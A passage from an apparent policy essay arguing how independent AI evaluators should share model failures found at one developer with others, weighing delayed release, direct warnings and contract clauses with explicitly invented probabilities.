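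The great advantage of release is that it reaches developers that share no evaluator with A. But 90 days is a long time when new models come out every few months, and not every failure has a patch. A fault from training may persist in several models. The 90 days should therefore start when A hears about the failure, with an extension if publishing the details would help attackers.

Finally, the evaluator could warn B directly without naming A. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes how researchers often report a flaw to only one AI developer when it affects many, and proposes a coordinated way to report it to all of them. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI normally reports flaws in other firms' software privately, but in certain circumstances it may share the information with others without the vendor's consent.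 It would therefore be awkward for OpenAI to argue that an evaluator should never have a similar freedom when the flaw is in OpenAI's own systems.

A warning is more likely than a silent test to lead to a repair, because B can start looking for the flaw without waiting for an evaluator to get access and build a test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each warned developer has a 50% chance of finding the flaw in its own system and then a 50% chance of repairing it. Each of the four other developers would then have a 25% chance of making a repair, so a warning would add one repair on average for each failure shared, compared with 0.3 for silent carrying. Developers would have to share 50% fewer failures to cancel that gain. They might well cut back more in response to warnings than to silent tests, since B learns from a warning that somebody had the problem, but the cut would have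 to be more than twice as large as the one that would cancel the gain from silent tests.

For failures that could seriously hurt people, contracts should therefore permit a direct warning, with or without A's consent. For lesser failures, a clause allowing de-identified lessons gives A more control and probably reduces its candour less, especially if all developers sign the same one. If a developer refuses any such term, the evaluator should keep to the contract it signed but insist on publishing the restriction. Readers of its report on B would then know that a clean result came from an evaluator that wasn't free to use everything it knew.
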